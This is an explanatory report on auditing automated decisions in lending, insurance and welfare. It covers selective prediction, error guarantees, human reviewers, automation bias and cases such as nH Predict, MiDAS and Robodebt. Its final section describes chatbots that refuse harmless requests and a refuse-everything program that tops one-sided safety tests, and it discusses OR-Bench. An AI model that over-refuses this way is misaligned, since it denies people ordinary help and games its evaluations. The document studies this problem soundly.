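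*Operational Compliance* (2015), a handbook chapter from the US housing department (HUD), tells lenders to review a random sample of rejected applications every month. It covers mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which is part of HUD. Reviewers must check that the stated reasons were valid, that someone with enough authority agreed to each rejection, and that the lender followed anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) doesn't include this review in its list of quality-control duties that HUD dropped in June 2026. HUD did drop a duty to search loan performance data for patterns of noncompliance, partly because lenders must already widen their file reviews when they find fraud or a pattern of deficiencies.

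### Letting the model refer uncertain cases

A lender can also have the model choose what people review. In selective prediction, a model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest. Two measures describe the result:

share decided = cases the model decides / all cases

selective error = wrong decisions among the cases it decides / cases it decides

Suppose 300 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, meaning that a full check of the file would reverse them, and the lender refers the least certain cases to human reviewers first.

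| Share decided by the model | Referred to people | Wrong decisions left with the model | Selective error | Errors caught per 100 extra referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 300 | 3.0% | – |
| 90% | 1,000 | 135 | 1.5% | 16.5 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 42 | 0.6% | 4.7 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 12 | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| 0% | 10,000 | 0 | undefined | 0.3 |

The last row has the same problem as a model that denies every loan. A model that refers every case makes no errors, and its selective error is 0/0. People do all the work and make all the mistakes, and at half an hour per file they would need 5,000 hours while applicants wait. A vendor could promise 99.5% accuracy on the cases its model decides, then meet that target by having it decide very few. A lender should therefore require a minimum share of cases decided as well as a maximum error. The last column helps the lender choose how many cases to refer.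 Reviewing files at random would find three errors per 100. Reviewing the first 1,000 referrals finds far more than that, but reviewing referrals beyond 3,000 finds fewer.

The measures also depend on a sensible definition of confidence. The faulty model gives everyone a 90% risk, which is far from the threshold, so a rule that refers only borderline scores to a person would refer nobody.

The FHA's automated mortgage scorecard, TOTAL, shows another way to divide decisions between software and people. As FHA described it in 2016, the scorecard and the lender's software either found an applicant's credit acceptable or referred the application to an underwriter. FHA policy barred lenders from denying anyone solely because of the scorecard's risk assessment. This protects applicants from automatic denial, but an underwriter can still deny them. If such a scorecard became too strict, it would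 accept fewer people and refer more, without denying anyone itself. A tester should ask what share of applicants was accepted, what share was referred, and how many of those referred eventually got a loan.

### What a guaranteed error rate requires

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, worked out how many checked cases it takes to guarantee a selective model's error rate. The user picks a maximum error rate α, say 10%, and an acceptable chance δ of issuing a false guarantee, say 5%. Before drawing the test cases, the user must fix four things: the model's confidence score, the groups that will each get a guarantee, the order in which to try thresholds, and the population the guarantee covers. The user then draws a fresh sample from that population, counts the errors among the cases the model decides in each group, and issues a guarantee only if

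P(this many errors or fewer, if the true error rate were α) ≤ δ / number of groups

With one group and no errors, 29 cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But a model with a true error rate of 5% will usually make at least one error in 29 cases. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs 179 cases, of which up to 11 can be wrong. If fifty groups each need a guarantee, it needs 450 cases per group, or 22,500 in all. If its true error rate is 9%, just inside the 10% limit, it needs 13,407 per group. A model that refers every case to people can't pass, because it has no decided cases to count.

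None of the experiments used lending data. In one, a language model chose which software function to call and succeeded 83% of the time. With an 80% precision guarantee, it could decide 79% of cases by itself. With a 90% guarantee, the share fell to 17%, or 9% when each of four types of function needed its own guarantee. Adding groups sometimes increased the share, because each group can have its own threshold. For a recommendation model, the share rose from 65% to 79% when the researchers applied the guarantee separately to two groups, then fell to 47% with eighteen groups.

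A lender can merge groups to get enough cases for each guarantee. In simulations, the share of cases decided was 15.7 percentage points higher with the best merging than with a simple rule that balanced group sizes, but finding the best merging required perfect knowledge of each group's error rate. A planner that estimated the rates from limited data gained 0.5 points, and one that chose among candidate groupings using separate data gained 6.0. Priye and colleagues warn against merging legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups, so a lender that needs separate results for men and women can't merge those two groups.

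A guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. In one test, requests outside the model's scope became more common, and an old policy's precision fell to 75%. In another, the researchers turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, checking new cases restored precision to 91%, but only by roughly halving the share of cases decided. At 10%, no guarantee was possible. A monitor detected an even smaller change, of 2.5%, only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

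For a lender, the amount of review work depends on what counts as an error. If an error means wrong data or a broken rule, reviewers could check 179 files in about 90 hours, although a 1% limit on the error rate would require at least 299 files, even if none contained errors. If an error means a wrong prediction of repayment, the lender again has to wait for results on approved loans and has none for denied applicants.

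Lenders also can't safely copy a referral threshold from elsewhere. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested models that pick an answer from a list and should decline when the right answer is missing. A threshold set for sorting encyclopedia entries made one model decline 69.3% of answerable cases when it had to identify emotions. A threshold set on the emotion task never made the model decline, so on news articles the model detected none of the missing answers. Resetting the threshold on 80 pairs of local examples raised detection to 82.5%, with 3.3% of answerable cases wrongly declined. A lender that buys a model with a preset referral rule should run the same kind of test on its own loan applications.

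### What reviewers can establish and what they should record

A reviewer with the complete file can tell whether the data were wrong, whether the lender broke its own policy, and whether the explanation given to the applicant matches the reason for the denial, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. "Denial upheld" should therefore mean only that the reviewer found no fault, and the review form shouldn't have a box for "would have defaulted".

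The record of a review might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Why the lender picked the file | Random sample of denials |
| Original decision | Denied: predicted risk 19%, threshold 13.8%, model version 3.1 |
| Evidence checked | Payslips, bank statements, credit report |
| Finding | The system recorded $1,050 a month, but the payslips show $1,050 a week, or $4,550 a month |
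| Severity | High: with the correct income the risk is 8%, which reverses the decision |
| Root cause | The document reader misreads weekly payslips from one payroll company |
| Person responsible and deadline | Head of data intake, ten working days |
| Remedy for the applicant | Application reopened |
| Similar cases | Search all denials since the reader's last update |

The first entry matters because a lender that mixes random and flagged files will calculate the wrong error rate. Most of the others have counterparts in Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025). Under those rules, lenders grade defects by severity, set a target rate for the worst ones, and use the random sample to measure themselves against it at least quarterly. When a trend appears, they must write a plan that gives the root cause, the people responsible and the deadline. They keep the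 records for at least three years, and an independent audit checks whether other business units influenced the reviewers. In a later revision, Fannie Mae asks for a summary of corrective actions instead of a full management report.

Each finding should go to whoever can fix its cause. The payslip error goes to the team that runs the document reader. That team should correct the program and rescore every application the error affected, since one such error in a random sample of 100 denials suggests about 30 among all 3,000. If the data were right but a rule excluded people it was never meant to cover, the finding goes to the owner of the credit policy. If the data and rules were right but the prediction makes no sense, for instance because paying off a car loan raised the applicant's predicted risk, it goes to the model's developers. They can test whether the same thing happens to other applicants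 and add a case to the benchmark. If the letter blamed low income when the denial was based on overdrafts, the finding goes to the people who write the explanations.

Developers shouldn't treat reviewers' verdicts as repayment data or label every rejected applicant a defaulter, because neither a verdict nor a rejection shows whether the applicant would have repaid. When a reviewer reverses a denial and the lender makes the loan, the borrower's repayment record can go into the training data. The lender should mark these loans as selected by a reviewer, because they don't represent everyone the model denied.

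## Whether human reviewers correct the model's mistakes

A lender can pick the right files for review and still gain nothing, because reviewers may accept whatever the model decided or overturn its correct decisions. Researchers have tested this with members of the public, with bank staff and at working lenders. Reviewers helped mainly when they had relevant information that the model lacked.

### People shown a default prediction

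In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 732 people in the United States to estimate the default risk of past LendingClub loans. Each participant read 40 short profiles drawn from 300 real loans, 26% of which had defaulted, and chose a risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers. Some saw only the profile, while others also saw the prediction of a model with an AUC of 0.71. The table shows the average squared error for some of the arrangements (lower is better).

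| What participants saw | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.243 |
| Profile and prediction, then the loan's real outcome after each answer | 0.221 |
| Profile and prediction | 0.198 |
| Profile first, then the prediction and a chance to revise | 0.187 |
| The model alone | 0.177 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but they still did worse than the model alone in every arrangement. Someone who answered 30% every time would have had an error of about 0.194, slightly lower than the error of people who saw the profile and prediction together.

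Participants also couldn't judge how accurate they or the model were. In one version, seeing which features had raised or lowered the prediction led them to rely on the model more when its predictions were better, but didn't make their answers more accurate. The profiles contained the same seven facts the model had used, so participants had no extra information to help them correct it.

People did best when they answered before seeing the model's prediction. Even their first answers, with an error of 0.201, were better than those of the profile-only group, apparently because they had learned from the model's predictions on earlier loans. Showing participants the real outcome after each answer made them less accurate. A loan either defaults or doesn't, and many participants began to answer with near certainty. Answers of 0% became 2.8 times as common after the first loan.

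Seeing a prediction can also make people stricter. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020), 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about either pretrial detention or government home-improvement loans. Seeing a prediction made their risk estimates more accurate. In the loan decisions, it also made them less willing to lend at every level of risk they perceived, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. A lender that adds reviewers to reduce excessive denials could therefore get more denials if it shows those reviewers the risk score. But the participants weren't loan officers, and their decisions didn't affect real borrowers.

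### Lenders who could overrule the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit and use a scoring company's model to decide how much credit each customer gets. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the credit line the model recommended. The companies with the slider outperformed the others on customers' later payments and credit scores.

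The slider improved credit risk only for private customers with no public accounts and no social media presence. It made no measurable difference for other private customers or for public companies. When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. A supplier profits from the sale as well as the credit, so a bank shouldn't expect the same results.

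*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese small-business lender that let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to offset the risk, and the system rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. In response, the lender brought people back, hiring loan officers who now read the system's report, usually spend about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant, and make the final decision.

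The researchers analyzed about 18,500 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended denying 61% of them. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, slightly less than the 13,377 yuan the researchers estimated for the system's recommendations. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but some large losses pulled down their average.

This comparison probably undervalues the officers. When the system had recommended a denial, the researchers still credited it with the profit from lending on the terms it suggested, even though a real denial would have earned nothing. The comparison therefore tests how well the officers set loan amounts and interest rates more than whether they were right to overturn denials. It also leaves out everyone the officers denied.

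*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on wrongful loan denials, whose results Lu discusses in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The researchers varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a highly accurate algorithm's recommendations. Evaluators who saw them didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree, typically ones where its reasons seemed inconsistent. Wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in risky approvals. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

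In an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, *1+1 > 2?* found that people needed both explanations and extensive information to achieve a lower default rate than the machine alone. A lender that gives reviewers both should compare approval rates as well as default rates.

Human review can work against the applicant. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub borrowers whom the platform randomly selected for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. These borrowers paid higher interest rates than borrowers with identical recorded profiles. The rate changes helped predict who would default, so the reviewers had found risks that the algorithm had missed.

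*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. In the slider experiment, by contrast, people helped most with obscure companies. The likely explanation for the difference is that a program is good at combining the many figures in a complex file, while a person may be able to supply information missing from an obscure company's file. A lender that refers difficult applications to people should start with those that are missing information.

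Evidence from medicine also suggests that extra information matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, but information about the patient's context did.

### Automation bias and selective overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its answers less carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. People may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence against it. A loan reviewer who has read "predicted risk 19%" may not notice that the payslips are weekly. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

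In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions barely affected experts' decisions. This independence helps when the algorithm is wrong, but reviewers who ignore every prediction also lose the benefit of the good ones.

A European Commission experiment found that professionals often rejected an AI system's advice but were still influenced by its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half of them from banking. The bankers chose between pairs of real people to lend to in an investment game. Some got advice from an AI system that favored men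 and Germans, and others from one that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told participants that relying on the first system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and biased systems equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Without AI advice, they had tended to favor women, but with the biased system they favored men. They also overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. Warning reviewers that a model is biased therefore isn't enough to protect applicants from it.

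*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains how review can make discrimination worse. Suppose a lender's software flags uncertain predictions and asks a person to decide. If the model's prediction favored approval but the reviewer denies the loan, the applicant would have been better off without the review. If reviewers do this more often to one group, they add discrimination that the model's decisions didn't contain. A tester can detect this by counting reversals in each direction for each group.

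Green and Chen's 2019 experiment offers a more precise measure of how far a model's prediction moves a reviewer:

influence = (final estimate − estimate without the model) / (model's estimate − estimate without the model)

If a reviewer would have said 10%, sees a prediction of 20% and settles on 18%, the prediction's influence score is 0.8, because the reviewer moved 8 of the 10 points toward it. In a part of the experiment about criminal defendants, participants often saw a prediction higher than people's usual estimate. In those cases, the influence score was 0.50 for Black defendants but only 0.12 for white defendants. Asking participants for their own estimate first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

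### Time pressure and one-sided rewards

Chen and colleagues estimated how working conditions at the Chinese lender affected officers' profit relative to the system's recommendations. Busy hours and the half hour before dinner reduced it by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the amount lent, and complex applications by about 0.7% to 1.4%. Personal connections and pressure to meet approval targets had effects of about 0.6% to 1.1%. Officers did better when they used information the system didn't have, such as whether a borrower's family would help repay.

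The lender had paid more attention to how many loans its officers approved than to how those loans turned out. In July 2024, it began explicitly counting the default rate of each officer's recent loans in their evaluation. Officers then made better use of their extra information, and personal connections and end-of-week targets harmed their decisions less. Fatigue and complexity harmed their decisions more, perhaps because the job now demanded more thought.

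A lender that penalizes reviewers only for defaults creates the opposite problem. Suppose a reviewer finds that a denied applicant's true risk of default is 8%. At the earlier figures of $800 earned on a repaid loan and $5,000 lost on a default, approving the loan would earn the lender an expected $336. But the reviewer faces an 8% chance of a penalty for reversing the denial and no chance of one for upholding it, so a cautious reviewer will uphold it. The South African loan officers described earlier had a similar incentive.

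Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. The judges may have been responding to the same kind of pressure, since a judge can be blamed for a crime committed by someone on release but is seldom blamed for detaining someone who would have caused no harm.

A fairer rule would assess reviewers on whether the evidence available at the time supported their findings. A single default doesn't show that a reversal was wrong, because even in a group with an 8% risk, about one borrower in twelve will default.

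### Green's critique and the case for review

Green examined 41 policy documents that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Officials worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid, so they require a person to check its decisions. That makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt, although most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct it. Officials can therefore adopt a flawed system with less scrutiny than it would otherwise have received.

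Human review can also shift blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed a careless investigation, even though he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a paper on consumer lending, notes that organizations use human reviewers to assign liability as well as to correct errors. An executive who set an overly strict threshold could say that a person approved every denial.

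Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed review works, and to win public approval before adopting it. A private lender has no equivalent of this public approval, but it can test its reviewers before relying on them.

The lending experiments support a more favorable view of human review. Lu argues that review works when a lender decides who makes the final decision, sets rules for overriding the model, and regularly checks how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Green also accepts that better design could improve review, and mentions asking people for their own judgment first as a promising approach.

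A harder objection to human review is that organizations adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions. This is a serious problem if reviewers have to predict who will repay, but less serious if they only check whether the system misread a payslip, which requires no forecast.

But careful reviewers can't fix a bad model or lending policy one file at a time. Green advises improving an algorithm that needs many overrides, or no longer using it. That seems relevant to the Chinese lender, whose system had recommended denying most of the loans its officers made. Applicants there now have a better chance of getting a loan, but that chance depends on a short interview and on how tired the officer is.

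### Conditions for effective review

| Condition | What a tester should look for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment first | Reviewers record a finding before they can see the score | Reduced errors and racial gaps in Green and Chen's experiment |
| Information the model lacked | Original documents, or a conversation with the applicant | Helped in the experiments on lenders and radiologists |
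| Authority to overturn | Reviewers can change the decision, and some do | A reviewer who can only comment can't correct anything |
| Enough time | Files per reviewer per day, and results at busy and quiet times | Officers did worse when tired in Chen and colleagues' study |
| Balanced rewards | Wrongful denials count against reviewers as well as wrongful approvals | Otherwise upholding a denial is always safer |
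| Planted test cases | Files with known errors, mixed with ordinary ones | Shows how many errors reviewers miss |
| Feedback | Results on planted cases, and default rates for groups of similar loans | Outcomes of single loans made predictions worse in Green and Chen's experiment |
| Measured reversal rates | Separate rates for each reviewer, direction and applicant group | Reveals selective overriding |

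None of these experiments tested everything on the list together, and none tested the use of planted test cases, so a lender should run its own trial. It could randomly assign files to two review procedures and compare how many known errors reviewers find under each.

### What a low reversal rate means

The reversal rate doesn't measure how many wrong denials reviewers miss. If reviewers check 500 denials in a month and correctly reverse 10, the rate is 2% whether those 10 were the only wrong denials or there were 50 and the reviewers missed the other 40.

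Green describes official guidance that treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. A lender that responded by setting a minimum reversal rate would encourage reviewers to overturn sound decisions. The share of complaints that lead to a reversal is also a poor guide, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to complain.

Planted errors can tell a good model from a passive reviewer. The lender takes 40 old files, changes the identifying details and adds a known error that caused a wrongful denial, such as another person's debt. It then mixes them in with the real ones. The total number of wrong denials is roughly

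correct reversals of real denials / share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 36 of the 40 planted errors (90%), the 10 correct reversals suggest about 11 wrong denials in all. If they find only eight (20%), the estimate is 50, and about 40 of those applicants are still wrongly denied. The estimate is rough with only 40 planted files. Finding eight is consistent with a true detection rate of about 10% to 35%, or roughly 30 to 100 wrong denials. Even at 35%, the reviewers would still be missing most of the errors.

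The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewers will look better than they are. Errors from past reviews are a good source. Reviewers should know that some files are tests but not which ones, and the lender must keep the test files out of its real lending records.

A reviewer who reverses every denial will catch every wrongful denial the lender plants as a test, so the lender also needs to plant correct denials and have a second person check the reversals. It should plant wrongful approvals too. If a reviewer catches 90% of those but only 20% of wrongful denials, the review protects the lender far better than it protects applicants.

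The lender can test for automation bias directly by giving different reviewers the same file with different scores. If reviewers uphold the denial when shown a predicted risk of 19% but question it when shown 8%, they are relying on the score instead of the evidence.

The lender should also plant a few test cases among those the reviewers check. In each, the model has denied a clearly strong applicant, but the data contain no errors and the denial breaks no rules. Reviewers who uphold these denials would probably not object to a model that denied everyone.

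## Insurance claims, welfare benefits and chatbots judged by one kind of error

A lender that denies every loan has no defaults, and organisations outside lending can improve their figures in a similar way. A health insurer that refuses every request never pays for unnecessary care. A benefits agency that treats every discrepancy as fraud misses no cheats, and a chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers.

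### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people in Medicare, the US government insurance program mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, many members need weeks of care in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how much to cover. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a program called nH Predict. Members suing the company say the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then predicts how long the patient will need care.

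The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let the program override patients' doctors. The plaintiffs say the company set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or fired those who deviated. Such a target would measure how closely staff followed the prediction, but not whether patients could manage at home.

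UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said that coverage decisions are made only by medical directors, "not by AI".

No court has decided who is right. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true because he was deciding only whether the case could continue. He ruled that federal Medicare law blocked most of the claims. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

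The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process. UnitedHealth had allegedly issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process, so that hardly any could reach a court.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the same court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the savings it expected on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay), its care coordinators' incentives, and its internal AI review board (*Order*, 2026). She cited a 2024 report in which the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee compared the company's denial rates over time.

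| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | Alleged and denied; the court has left it for later |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction | Alleged and denied |
| Patients win more than 90% of appeals | Alleged "upon information and belief", and denied |
| The denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict | Finding of the Senate staff |

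The Senate finding shows that UnitedHealth became stricter or that the requests changed. It doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

In its September 2026 answer, UnitedHealth notes that the court has not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for it and set the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may move, because the court told both sides to propose extensions in its *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1.

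Patients and families were harmed first, because they either paid for care themselves or went without it. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that other members were harmed too, because their premiums were meant to pay for clinician review they didn't get. The court has since let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

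### Why the reversal rate doesn't measure wrongful denials

News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that the figure is the alleged share of challenged denials that were reversed. Patients who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied, because someone with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal than someone who suspects the insurer was right.

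Suppose that appeals always reach the correct answer. Let e be the share of all denials that are wrong, w the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal, and r the share of rightly denied patients who appeal. Then

reversal rate = (e × w) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

An insurer might issue 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly denied patients appeal and 1% of the others do, 80 appeals will succeed and eight will fail. The reversal rate is 91%, although only 20% of the denials were wrong. If 900 of another insurer's 1,000 denials were wrong and 10% of patients appealed regardless of merit, its reversal rate would be 90%. That is slightly lower than the first insurer's rate, even though the second insurer made far more wrong denials.

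The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may have had the strongest cases.

Real appeal data leave a similar gap. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for nursing facility admission at 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a medical association, the insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials they appealed.

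Out of every 1,000 denials, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 820, so any number of them could have been wrong. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was sound, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 17% to 99%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because an insurer may reverse a denial after receiving documents it hadn't seen before. The inspector general, quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed and concluded that some patients had been denied necessary care.

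Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. According to the American Hospital Association, a second report found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. One insurer, CVS Health, denied 80% of requests for long-term hospital care. A regulator that looked only at reversal rates would worry more about nursing facilities, where insurers denied 12% of requests.

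Comparing types of insurance is just as awkward. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* summarizes an analysis of 2025 data by KFF, a health policy research organization. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for advance approval, and 67% of appealed decisions were overturned. Insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 18% of requests, and 43% of appealed decisions were overturned. The lower overturn rate might mean that marketplace insurers made fewer mistakes despite denying more, or that their members appealed weaker cases, and these figures don't show which.

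A random sample of denials can be used to estimate the error rate among all denials, including those that patients accepted. In 2022 the inspector general had experts check 250 denied requests for advance approval and 250 denied payments from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reported that the experts found 13% of the first group and 18% of the second were wrong. If these were simple random samples, the margins of error would be about four and five percentage points, respectively. The samples covered all kinds of care and didn't single out nH Predict, so they neither confirm nor refute the plaintiffs' 90% figure.

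The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a KFF study of marketplace plans, and the lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed that year, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers issued 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024, so about 3.6 million still went unappealed.

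Even the denial rate can mislead if the number of requests per member isn't reported with it. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), an account of the same data by an association of osteopathic internists, reports that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest rate, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0, so Elevance issued 12.6 denials per 100 members and UnitedHealth 12.8. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring advance approval for routine treatment that it nearly always approves, which helps no patient and gives doctors more paperwork.

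### Michigan's fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began looking for fraud in unemployment benefits in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and if the records disagreed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. As a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system could automatically find someone guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. Some of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts.

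A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds. The penalties went into a fund that the unemployment agency could use, and the fund's balance grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The agency therefore gained money from each finding of fraud and lost none when an innocent person didn't respond to an accusation, though this doesn't prove that anyone set a recovery target.

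The agency later reviewed the findings itself:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. News reports also give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims, most of which never led to an accusation.

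The error rate was lower when staff were involved, though still above 40%. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much they helped.

Claimants, their lawyers and a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015 exposed the fault. Michigan stopped the fully automated findings that August and eventually refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million, by which time some claimants had waited nearly nine years.

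### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government divided that total evenly across the year and treated the result as evidence of what people had earned while on benefits.

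Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000. The averaging method spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight she was out of work. If she couldn't find her payslips, which were sometimes years old, she received a bill.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

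Measuring the error rate is harder here than in Michigan. Every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid, but some of the people charged may have been overpaid, and nobody recalculated every case from fortnightly records. In early 2017 the government reported that about 20% of the people it had contacted owed nothing. That figure counted those who had managed to explain the discrepancy, much as an appeal statistic counts only those who appeal. It left out people who paid because they had no records or didn't know they could object.

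Individual appeals also failed to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of a government tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those decisions in court, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so officials could correct one person's debt and keep issuing others. In November 2019, in a test case backed by legal aid lawyers, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

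Robodebt started as a way to save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described how promised budget savings discouraged officials from facing doubts about whether the scheme was legal. The commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at about A$971 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had received debt notices and taken their own lives.

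The cost therefore fell first on benefit recipients and later on taxpayers. The government refunded the money it had collected, added A$112 million in the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Chatbots that refuse too much

If a safety test sends a chatbot only dangerous requests, a program that answers "I can't help with that" every time will get the top score. The same program would also refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer process. Researchers have used questions like this one, which sound violent but are harmless, to find models that refuse requests because of a word, regardless of its meaning in context.

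*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. It also has 600 harmful prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, a trade-off that a score from either set alone would have hidden.

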